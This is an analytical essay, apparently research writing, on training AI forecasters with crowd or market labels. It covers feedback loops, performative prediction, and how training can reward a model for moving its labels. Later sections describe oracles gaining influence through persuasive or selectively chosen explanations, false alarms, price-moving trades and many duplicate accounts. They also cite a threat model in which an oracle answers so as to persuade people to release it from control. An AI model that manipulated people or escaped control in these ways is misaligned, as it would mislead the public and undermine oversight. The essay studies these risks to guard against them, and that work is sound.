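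In Shimao's mathematical model, every investor has a private clue about an asset's future payoff and an algorithm that analyzes public data. When better AI explains more of the payoff from public data, the clue adds less to the investor's forecast. The investor then trades less on it, and less of the private information reaches the price. The response of an investor's holding to the clue is

β / (γ·v)

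where β is the clue's weight in the forecast, γ is the investor's aversion to risk and v is the remaining uncertainty. In a numerical example, upgrading the AI lowers β from 0.197 to 0.125. It also lowers v from 0.411 to 0.328, which makes the investor bolder and partly offsets the first effect. With γ at 0.9, the response falls from 0.53 to 0.42.

Shimao measures how precisely the price reveals investors' private information amid random buying and selling. This precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when one of two groups, making up 55% of investors, upgrades its AI. After everyone retrains on the new prices, it falls to 2.07, about 16% below its starting value.

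Most of the extra loss comes from investors who didn't upgrade. Precision falls to 1.99 if only those investors retrain, but stays at 2.27 if only the upgraded group does. The new AI changes prices, and investors with older algorithms learn from those prices and trade differently on their own clues. A forecasting bot could therefore affect a market price partly through other traders' models, even if those models are never given its forecasts.

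As the better AI spreads, the price gives 36% more information to an observer who can do only a simple analysis of public data, but 13% less to one who can already do the advanced analysis. Most people following a market resemble the first observer, while a capable AI model in training is closer to the second, so the price could become a better forecast for the public but a less informative label for that model. A 13% loss is modest, though, and the price would still be a useful label.

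Shimao also simulated markets in which investors use neural networks. When the whole upgrading group used a larger network, the improvement in predictions from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a small network and shrank by 6.8% for a large one. The precision of private information fell by 6.75% at first and was down 8.5% after six rounds of retraining. Retraining by investors who didn't upgrade lowered precision by 3 percentage points, but other effects partly offset this. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the markets were still changing when the simulation ended.

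All these results come from simulated markets for a dividend-paying asset, with no yes-or-no contracts. In 147 other versions of the mathematical model, the price also became more informative for the simple observer and less informative for the advanced one, but Shimao had excluded 33 versions that didn't reach a suitable equilibrium.

Two checks outside the simulated markets support parts of the argument. In 58,807 observations of US companies' quarterly earnings, adding current market data such as the share price reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In 50 test cases, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did when given the same private research estimate. Neither check shows that AI trading has removed private information from a real price.

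The mechanism could apply on Polymarket too. A trader who hears something from a diplomat will change her forecast less if her AI has already inferred most of it from public reports. But few traders are likely to have private information on a question about 2050, so the crowd label may lose little information there.

### How could anyone detect AI influence?

One approach is to check the crowd's calibration on resolved questions, using the outcomes and dated forecasts from both the crowd and the AI. Overall calibration is little evidence of influence, because a crowd can become better calibrated by copying a good model. Calibration on the questions where the crowd moved toward a published AI forecast is more informative. If the crowd went from 30% to 40% on many of these questions but only 32% of the events happened, it followed the AI too far. If 40% happened, the move was justified, though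 the label still became less independent.

When about 40% of events happen, this check needs roughly 750 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point error.

Researchers can check whether a crowd moves toward an AI forecast without waiting for outcomes. They need to know exactly when the AI forecast became public and have frequent records of the crowd forecast before and after. The main difficulty is that the crowd and the AI react to the same news. A platform could address this by publishing AI forecasts for a random half of its questions and keeping the rest private. If the crowd closes 8% of its gap with the AI on the published questions and 3% on the others, publication accounts for 5 percentage points. The experiment would still miss some influence, because people can ask a chatbot about any question.

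In a market, researchers can also check whether a price change lasts. Nechepurenko uses a variance ratio, which divides the variance of 30-minute price changes by six times the variance of 5-minute changes. The ratio is 1 if successive changes are unrelated, higher if they tend to continue in one direction, and lower if they tend to reverse. On Polymarket it was below 1 after the June 2024 presidential debate and above 1 after the assassination attempt in July. Researchers could calculate the ratio for the hours after an AI forecast appears to see whether traders kept moving the price in the same direction or undid the change. A lasting change would not prove the AI was right, as Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades on Manifold showed.

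AI influence could also reduce the spread among forecasters. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way toward the same number, the spread shrinks by that fraction. In the earlier example, the nine people's range shrank from 40 points to 30. To measure this effect, researchers need each person's forecasts over time as well as the published median.

News can also make people's forecasts more similar, and less disagreement isn't necessarily harmful. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that among professional economic forecasters, the crowd's error tended to be larger when individual estimates were more spread out. Spiro found no change in variance after ChatGPT's launch (p = 0.94), but that test compared the crowd's forecasts across different questions, so it could not have detected a smaller spread among the people answering one question.

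Clustering around an AI's answer would be a more specific sign of AI influence. Researchers could ask the main chatbots open forecasting questions every week, save the answers, and count how many people forecast within a point or two of them. An increase in such matches after a chatbot changed its answer, with no relevant news that week, would be hard to explain without AI influence. Metaculus already has the human forecasts, but someone would have to save the chatbots' answers at the time, because AI companies keep replacing their models and may not keep the old ones available.

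## Repeated training on labels the model has influenced

In a single round of training, labels that blend human and AI forecasts can produce a better model than human forecasts alone. But when developers retrain, each new model learns from labels that the previous one influenced, and an error too small to notice in one round can build up over several.

### How a small error grows

A simple calculation shows how large the error can become. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real platform. Suppose that people on their own would forecast h on some question, and that h is correct and doesn't change. The current AI model forecasts f, so with an influence weight of w the crowd label is

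label = (1 − w)·h + w·f

The developer trains the next model on this label. Training is slightly imperfect and always leaves the new forecast above the label by the same small amount, e. AI-written news summaries that make dramatic events sound too likely could have this effect. The next forecast is therefore

next f = (1 − w)·h + w·f + e

If d is the forecast's error, f − h, subtracting h from both sides gives

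next d = w·d + e

Each model's error d is w times the previous model's error, plus e. The error stops growing when d = wd + e, or d = e/(1 − w), so the forecast settles at h + e/(1 − w).

Suppose e is 0.02, w is 0.8 and the first model learns from human forecasts alone, so its error is 0.02. The second model's error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.036, the third's is 0.049 and the tenth's is 0.089. The error approaches 0.10 without passing it. If people on their own would put the chance of a nuclear detonation by 2050 at 20%, the model ends up at 30% and the crowd label at 28%, although no event has justified the change.

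A developer who compares each model with the labels it was trained on always finds a gap of 0.02, which implies a squared error of 0.0004. The real squared error at the resting point is 0.01, 25 times as large. Comparing each model with labels collected after its release doesn't help, because the crowd has already moved toward the new forecast. The gap from those later labels is only 0.004 for the first model and never exceeds 0.02.

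The table shows how the result depends on w when e is 0.02.

| Influence weight, w | Error at the resting point | Real squared error / apparent squared error | Rounds to reach 90% of the final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.027 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.100 | 25 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.200 | 100 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 0.400 | 400 | 45 |

The loop does serious damage only when w is high. At w = 0.25, it increases an initially small error by a third. Spiro's data suggest that the average w on Metaculus was unlikely to be above about 0.07 in early 2023, so the loop would have added almost nothing to the error then. Nobody has measured w since, so the row for 0.8 shows what could happen if people relied heavily on AI forecasts.

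### When w is 1 or e is 0

If w is 1, the label is the model's own forecast and h drops out of the formula. Each round adds another 0.02 to the forecast, without leveling off. A forecast that starts at 20% reaches 60% after 20 rounds and 100% after 40, while the gap between each model and its labels stays at 0.02. Even with perfect training, the forecast would stay where it started, because the labels add no independent information about the world. A crowd could come close to this if most of its members let a chatbot answer for them. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar concern about people who label training data and hand the work to AI models.

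If e is 0 and w is below 1, the loop does no lasting harm, but it corrects old errors slowly. With w at 0.8, a model that starts 10 points too high is 8 points too high after one round and 6.4 after two. The error halves about every three rounds, whereas training on people's own forecasts would remove it in one. The model also responds slowly to news. If people's own forecast jumps from 20% to 40%, the next label is only 24%, and the model takes four rounds to move more than halfway to 40%.

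Errors also accumulate much less if their direction varies between rounds. Suppose each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, as likely to be too low as too high. If w is 0.8, the standard deviation of the total error settles at 0.033, compared with a total error of 0.10 for a constant error of 0.02 per round. If w is 1, it reaches 0.10 after 25 rounds, compared with 0.50 for the constant error. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on generated data as a random walk and similarly finds that biased estimation speeds up the model's decline.

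Lee and colleagues propose expanding forecasting datasets from about 10,000 training examples to more than 100,000. This should reduce random errors, but an error that every label shares would remain.

### Retraining and stable points

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a developer releases a model, collects data that the release has affected and trains again. In one example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own release produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back.

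"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. With squared error, the crowd loop converges if w, the weight the crowd gives the AI's forecast, is below 1. If training adds no error, the only stable forecast is h, the forecast the crowd would make without the AI. If each round of training adds a constant error e, the stable forecast differs from h by e/(1 − w).

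Another of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose its probability of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% then makes the probability 74%. Repeated retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then 74.8%, and it eventually settles at 75%. That forecast is correct, because it makes the coin land heads 75% of the time.

On the nuclear question, the forecast changes the label and leaves the event alone. The model settles at 30% while the real chance is still 20%. Convergence shows only that the model and the crowd have stopped moving each other. Even where a forecast does change the event, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one. (Whether a forecaster might gain by moving the label on purpose is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

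The closest published result to the crowd loop comes from Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*. They consider a program that tags photos. Some users accept its tags and post the photos online, where the developer later collects them as training data. Suppose each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the model, and training adds at most δ of bias. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total bias can never exceed

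δ·(m + k)/m

If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5δ. This has the same form as e/(1 − w) with w = 0.8, but these datasets contain separate human and model labels, while a crowd forecast combines human and model input in one number.

Tests of the result used images. In one dataset, the categories studied were chosen because they already leaned female, and 70% of their labels were "female". The first model trained on this dataset answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of training, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half.

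In another dataset, half the pictures showed dogs, and the first model reproduced that share well. Over 90 rounds, the share of dogs in the models' answers rose by less than one percentage point. Accuracy also improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rising bias. The two experiments suggest that the error added in each round matters at least as much as the share of labels the model supplies.

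Part of that error came from how the models answered. If two thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable hospital photos are nurses, a model that always gives the most likely answer will tag them all as nurses. A forecaster can avoid this by reporting 67%. But even a forecaster that gives probabilities may exaggerate them, and then e isn't constant. Suppose each model moves its forecast 10% further from 50% than the label was, so that a label of 40% becomes a forecast of 39%. With w at 0.8, the forecast for a question on which people would say 40% ends up at about 32%. If the exaggeration is 25% or more, the forecast keeps moving until it reaches 0%.

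### Results from models trained on generated data

A larger body of research concerns models that learn from text or images made by earlier models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiments, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. In the process researchers call model collapse, errors first accumulate and the model drifts from the original data. Later, rare events disappear permanently from its output.

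The loss of rare events doesn't apply directly to crowd labels, because a median is a single number. But if a developer also trained on the comments in which forecasters explain their reasoning, an argument that only one forecaster in a hundred makes might disappear after a few rounds of training, even if it was right.

Collapse caused by random sampling can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that when a model repeatedly learns a bell curve from its own samples, the spread shrinks to zero after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. With 10,000 samples per round, that takes about 10,000 rounds, whereas the systematic error in the crowd example causes most of its damage in 11 rounds.

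Keeping the original human data limits the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of retraining in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When generated data replaced the old data each round, the squared error of simple linear models grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When the new data was added to all the old data, the error stayed below a fixed limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives that limit for linear regression as π²/6, or about 1.645, times the error of the first model. The error stays bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data when it is added, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch's. The total over all batches, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6.

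Old labels help less against a systematic error. Suppose the developer in the crowd example keeps every label and trains each model on their average. After ten rounds the error is 0.046, about half of what it would be without the old labels. But it still approaches 0.10, because each model still adds 0.02 in the same direction. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on generated data and reports that collapse was slow or absent, depending on how much new real data each round added. For a crowd label, the equivalent of new real data would be new human forecasts made without AI in each round.

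Old human forecasts also go out of date, whereas a picture of a dog taken in 2020 is still a picture of a dog. A forecast about nuclear war made in August 2020 was not influenced by ChatGPT, but it also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A developer who relies on such forecasts avoids the feedback loop but misses six years of news.

The calculation so far has assumed that h, people's own opinion, stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people change too. Users repeatedly choose the outputs they like best, the developer retrains on those choices, and the users' tastes move toward what the retrained model produces. Without outside data, whichever kind of output starts with a large enough advantage eventually takes over. If each round includes enough data from a fixed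 outside source, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts. The paper's experiments with image and text generators supported these results.

Their users pick outputs instead of stating probabilities, but a similar change makes the crowd loop worse. Suppose people's own opinion moves 5% of the way toward each new model's forecast. With w at 0.8 and e at 0.02, the loop no longer has a resting point. Eventually, people's opinion and the model's forecast both rise by about 0.4 percentage points a round, or 10 points in 24 rounds. In practice, news would often pull people back. But a developer couldn't restore h just by asking people to forecast without AI, because they would already have absorbed some of the model's earlier forecasts. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes the related point that people can go on spreading a model's phrasing even if nobody retrains the model.

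None of this research used crowd probabilities as labels, so applying it to forecasting is an inference. The inference is strongest for Taori and Hashimoto's result, because it concerns labels and its arithmetic is almost the same as in the forecasting case.

### What the calculation leaves out

The influence weight w differs between questions, and using its average can understate the error. Suppose w is 0.65 on half the questions and 0.95 on the other half, for an average of 0.8. If errors on one question don't affect the others, the resting errors are 0.057 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.23. If the model instead has one general lean that affects every question equally, the resting error depends on the average w and is 0.10. Real models probably fall between these cases.

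The strength of the AI's influence can also depend on what it forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's assumed response curve, the forecast matches the resulting probability at 10%, 60% and 90%. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts slightly below 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts slightly above 60% rises to 90%. The same could happen with a crowd of forecasters who ignored mild AI forecasts but followed alarming ones. The final label would then depend on the first model's forecast.

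Several developers' models can influence the same crowd. Suppose two models each contribute 40% of the label and each adds an error of +0.02. Their forecasts settle 0.10 too high, as they would if one model contributed 80%. A developer who considered only her own model's share would expect an error of 0.033. But if one model's error is +0.02 and the other's is −0.02, the errors cancel in the label and neither grows. The models that Spiro tested all leaned toward Yes, which makes cancellation less likely. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models training on one another's data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) has since analyzed networks of such models, and treats a single model that learns only from its own output as a special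 case.

People may learn to discount AI forecasts. If they noticed that the forecasts were too high and w fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the resting error would fall from 0.10 to 0.033. But they need outcomes to learn this, and while a question is open they see only that the AI and the crowd roughly agree, which looks like a reason to trust the AI more.

Training on the outcomes of resolved questions corrects the model directly. If a fifth of the training labels are outcomes and the model has the same bias on every question, the error at which repeated training settles falls from 0.10 to about 0.056. This correction works only if the model's errors on resolved questions are similar to its errors on unresolved ones.

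### Questions that never resolve

The loop is most dangerous on questions that never resolve, because most of the corrections just described depend on outcomes. Traders never get paid for correcting the price, people never find out that they should discount the AI, and developers can't check the model's calibration. People also have little evidence of their own on many of these questions, so they may lean more heavily on an AI forecast, which would raise w, though no study has tested this.

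Small errors matter more when the probability is low. The Metaculus crowd puts the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 1%, and nobody would be left to resolve that question as Yes. If w were 0.8 and each round of training put the model's forecast 0.2 percentage points above its labels, the forecast would rise over repeated rounds from 1% toward 2%. A developer would see a gap of only 0.2 points between the model and its labels and could reasonably think the model was working well.

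Questions with vague terms may have no crowd forecast either. If a developer trains on the model's own later forecast instead, as Lee and colleagues suggest, w is 1 and a constant error keeps accumulating over rounds of training without levelling off.

### Has anyone observed the loop?

Nobody appears to have observed this loop across successive generations of real forecasters. Researchers would need several models trained one after another on live crowd forecasts, and evidence that each model influenced the next one's labels. Levy trained models on market prices, but only for one generation. Spiro compared a human crowd before and after ChatGPT's launch, but nobody in that study trained a new model on the later forecasts.

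Evidence from outside forecasting is also limited. *Model Collapse* (2026) says that researchers have seen collapse mainly in experiments. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that bias grows from one generation of models to the next and passes to people, but they are writing about social bias.

Parts of the loop have appeared in practice. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations because they worried that their system was learning from its own output online. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a closer parallel in Perspective, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity. Developers used it to filter training data, label examples for new classifiers and evaluate the results. If Perspective wrongly scored a harmless phrase as toxic, a classifier could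 learn the mistake and then score well for repeating it.

Researchers could test the training half of the loop with little compute by using small models like Levy's. They could train one on human forecasts made before ChatGPT, mix its answers into the labels at a known w, train the next model on the result and repeat this ten times. If they used resolved questions, they could compare the forecasts with outcomes at every round. The experiment would show whether e is constant, random or close to zero, but not how much weight real people give to AI forecasts.

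## When moving the label pays better than predicting the event

So far, the model's influence on its labels has been a side effect, and the damage has come from small errors. But influence also improves the model's score, so some kinds of training could favor models that change people's forecasts over models that predict events well.

### Guessing the crowd's forecast and changing it

As the first section showed, an oracle whose label is a crowd forecast can lower its loss by guessing what the crowd will say. If it can influence the crowd, it can also lower its loss by moving that label toward its own forecast.

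Let f be the oracle's forecast and h the forecast people would make without it. As before, the label is (1 − w)·h + w·f, where w is the influence weight. The gap between the forecast and the label is then

f − (1 − w)·h − w·f = (1 − w)·(f − h)

The oracle answers before people do, so h is still uncertain. If its expected value is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the expected squared error is

expected loss = (1 − w)²·[(f − μ)² + σ²]

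The part in square brackets is the loss without influence. Influence multiplies it by (1 − w)², which is 0.04 when w is 0.8.

Suppose the oracle's information supports a 30% chance of some event, while people on their own would probably say about 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column of the table assumes that 30% is the true probability and that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

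| Forecast | w | Loss without influence | Change due to influence | Loss against crowd label | Loss against outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 50% (guessing the crowd) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% (honest) | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.048 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 90% (false) | 0.8 | 0.17 | −0.1632 | 0.0068 | 0.57 |

The false forecast of 90% has a lower loss against the crowd label than the uninfluential guess of 50% because it raises the expected label to 82%. It is 60 points too high, and it is by far the worst forecast in the table when scored against the outcome.

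Influence lowers the loss whichever direction it moves the human forecasts. At a weight of 0.8, the honest forecast has a lower loss than the false one only because 30% is closer to what people would have said without the AI's influence. If they had been likely to say 80%, the false forecast would have had the lower loss.

If w is the same for every forecast, the best number to report is still 50%, which is what people would say on their own. This changes if some forecasts attract more attention than others. If people give an unremarkable 50% a weight of 0.1 and an alarming 90% a weight of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.0081 for reporting 50% and 0.0068 for reporting 90%, so the false alarm scores better.

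Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split a model's loss the same way the table does. They call it learning when a model fits the existing data, and steering when it moves people toward data that it can fit better. Steering can reduce the loss without pulling people toward the model's own number. If everyone read the same AI-written briefing and their forecasts became easier to predict, with σ falling from 0.10 to 0.05, the loss from guessing the crowd's forecast would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025.

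### Forecasts that change the event

Most of the theory concerns forecasts that affect the event itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that forecasters can account for a forecast's effect. They proved that at least one forecast will come true after publication, provided that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome.

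If a small change in the forecast can make the outcome's probability jump, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always works, any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many.

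Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied the problem to AI. They assumed the worst about an oracle's abilities, including that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from their control. If release brings the highest reward, a reward-maximizing oracle gives that answer. In a milder example, a forecast of a company's profit influences investors and customers. The actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, and the only forecast that comes true is 10.5.

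Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for an oracle with readers are those where it can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it. Asking what a crowd of its readers will believe comes close to this. (The next section covers their main remedy, an oracle that answers as if nobody will read it.)

Even when a correct forecast exists, a proper scoring rule can reward a different one. In the main model of Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event to

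α·forecast + (1 − α)·original probability

This is the same formula as for the crowd label, with α in place of w, but here it gives the probability of the event. Suppose the original probability is 30% and α is 0.25. A forecast of 30% leaves the probability at 30%, so it is correct, and its expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A forecast of 20% lowers the probability to 27.5%, so it is wrong, but its expected score is 0.205. The forecast with the best expected score is 20%, or 0% if α is 0.375 or more.

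A forecaster can improve its expected score by pushing an event toward certainty, because near-certain events are easier to score well on. A perfect forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 on an event with a 30% chance but only 0.09 on one with a 10% chance. Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the original probability can be the best report only if it is 0%, 50% or 100%. The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. If voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win, confident forecasts make the result less certain, and the best-scoring forecasts are too cautious. Fines for misreporting would reduce the distortion, but Chan notes that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

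The same preference for predictable events can distort advice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a user must choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. If the forecaster reports honestly, the user picks the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.693. If it falsely gives that action a 20% chance, the user picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562.

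Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it equals the probability that results from publishing it, and they worked out how far the best-scoring forecast can be from that probability. On a yes-or-no question with the Brier score, the gap is at most α times the forecast's distance from 50%. Chan's model reaches this limit in the example above. The 20% forecast is 30 points from 50%, and a quarter of that is 7.5 points, the gap between 20% and 27.5%.

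For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule can always keep the error that small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

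They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen response to each forecast. In the 948 simulations that finished, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, about the same as being 7 points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. A quarter of the errors were above 0.138. However, the forecast alone determined the probabilities in these simulations, and most real forecasts have much less influence.

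### What changes when the score depends on opinion

When the label is a crowd's probability instead of a Yes or No outcome, near-certain events are no longer easier to score well on. A crowd at 50% is as easy to match as a crowd at 5% if both are equally predictable. An oracle therefore gains nothing by exaggerating toward 0% or 100% unless extreme forecasts influence the crowd more.

But with a crowd label, a forecast can match its label without being useful. In the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, people can rely on an honest forecast because it gives the real probability of the event. Here, the oracle's information supports 30%, but the forecast that matches its label is 50%, because publishing 50% leaves people at 50%. If w is 1, every forecast matches its label, so reports of 30%, 50% and 90% would all receive a perfect score.

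Opinions are also easier to change than many events. On the nuclear question, α is probably close to 0 even if w is large. Crowd scoring can therefore create an incentive to influence people on questions where outcome scoring would create almost none.

An oracle scored on outcomes might raise its score by causing a bank run. Scoring it on crowd opinion is safer in one way, because it would then gain only from leading people to expect a run. This benefit is limited, because people who expect a bank run tend to withdraw their money.

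*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a general trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the developer's sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Crowd labels carry a similar risk because the people who read the AI forecast also supply the labels, so their agreement can look like confirmation even when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

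### When training would reward influence

Whether training rewards influencing the labels depends first on when the developer collects them. Levy trained models on Polymarket prices that already existed, so none of the 16 answers to a question could change the price used to score them. This training fully rewards guessing the crowd's forecast but does not directly reward moving it.

If the developer publishes forecasts first and collects labels afterward, the training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a developer who compares each forecast with its label and adjusts the model to bring its forecast closer. This update doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed the label, so it doesn't reward influence. Under suitable conditions, the model settles on a stable forecast, which in the crowd example is 50%, the same answer that guessing gives.

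Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, make a whole answer more likely when it earns a high reward, whatever the reason for the reward. A language model's answer can include an explanation as well as a number. Suppose people would forecast 50% without seeing the model's forecast. The model produces two answers, 30% and 50%, and the developer publishes only the 30% answer, with its explanation.

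- If the explanation is persuasive and w is 0.8, the label becomes 34%. The published answer has a squared error of 0.0016 and the unpublished one 0.0256, so training makes answers like the published one more likely.
- If the explanation is weak and w is 0.2, the label becomes 46%. The two errors are reversed, and training makes answers like the published one less likely.

Over many questions, this training would favor persuasive explanations without checking them against the event. This might be harmless or even useful, since good explanations often persuade people because they're right. But a misleading explanation would earn the same reward if it persuaded people equally well.

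Training would need a lot of data to detect a small effect. Suppose one style of explanation raises w from 0.05 to 0.10. For the honest forecast of 30%, the expected loss falls from 0.045 to 0.041, while chance differences in what people say make the loss on a single question vary by almost 0.04. If people's forecasts follow a bell curve, a developer would need about 2,000 published forecasts, half in each style, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Metaculus' bot tournament in spring 2026 scored only 297 questions. Fewer than 20 forecasts would be enough to detect an increase in w from 0 to 0.8.

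In a small simulation, Hudson deliberately trained neural networks in a way that rewarded influence. The networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, a simulated user chose an action based on those predictions, and training took account of how each prediction changed the user's choice. The networks became more accurate about the actions the user chose, because they steered the user toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The networks steered the user less when Hudson removed the effect on the user's choice from training.

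### Selection can reward influence by accident

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a developer might unintentionally reward a model for influencing its data. The incentive is present if influencing the data would improve the model's score. It stays hidden if the model learns as though its influence made no difference, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

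In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average 0. The best prediction for both is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program can give up some accuracy now to make the next round easier. Ordinary training almost never led to this behavior.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The scoring stayed the same, but with large populations the programs often learned to influence the next round, because programs that did so happened to score well and the selection step copied them.

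In the other test, programs play a game in which cooperating lowers their reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. The programs were supposed to maximize only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led many of them to cooperate. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, also led to cooperation, even without any selection. In three of five runs, the Q-learning programs cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

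Q-learning used only the current reward in these runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so most rounds in which it cooperated came right after another cooperative round and included the extra point. It wrongly credited that point to its current action. A forecasting model could benefit from a similar error. If it always writes persuasively, its earlier forecasts have already moved the crowd, which is partly why its new forecasts score well.

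The third experiment simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests a weak model may show no sign of the problem.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that each program's influence benefited the next program to arrive. This nearly eliminated the behavior in the two simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender.

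Developers are also likely to keep using whichever forecasting models score best, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. Suppose a developer releases two versions of a model that make identical forecasts of 30%, but one writes better and has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Measured against each version's own crowd labels, the expected loss is 0.0125 for the better writer and 0.0405 for the other. The developer would keep the more influential version and might reasonably believe it was more accurate.

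This selection is much weaker than in the experiments. A company chooses among a few versions a year, while population-based training can replace programs every few steps. Krueger and colleagues found fewer failures with smaller populations and longer gaps between replacements. Their programs were also tiny compared with language models. The experiments therefore show that selection can reveal the incentive, but not how often it would in forecasting.

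### How a forecaster could gain influence

The simplest way for a model to gain influence is to write a persuasive explanation, and many forecasting bots already have to post explanations with their forecasts. A model can also choose its evidence selectively. If ten facts bear on a possible war and five of them suggest it is likely, the model can include only those five, and a reviewer who checked every sentence would find no false statement.

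A bot with money can move a market price by trading. In the earlier example, pushing the price up by 10 points had an expected cost of only about 2 units. The new price can also change the beliefs of people who never trade. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises this concern about elections, where someone might manipulate a price to influence voters' beliefs.

On a site that publishes a median, a developer could instead post the same forecast from many accounts, like the 30 bots in the earlier Metaculus example.

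A model can also gain influence by becoming popular. *Performative Market Making* (2025) describes a market in which many traders use the same model to value an asset. Their trades pull the price toward the model's valuation, and the price follows the model more closely as this feedback gets stronger. The influence weight would rise even if none of the model's answers became more persuasive.

In a simplified market that Oesterheld and colleagues analyze, traders have little to gain from misreporting if there are many of them, each acting independently with a small share of the money. The published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money, and it affects the event. If a trader has 5% of the weight and each point of the market's forecast moves the event's probability by half a point, the trader's best-scoring forecast misses the resulting probability by at most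 1.25 points.

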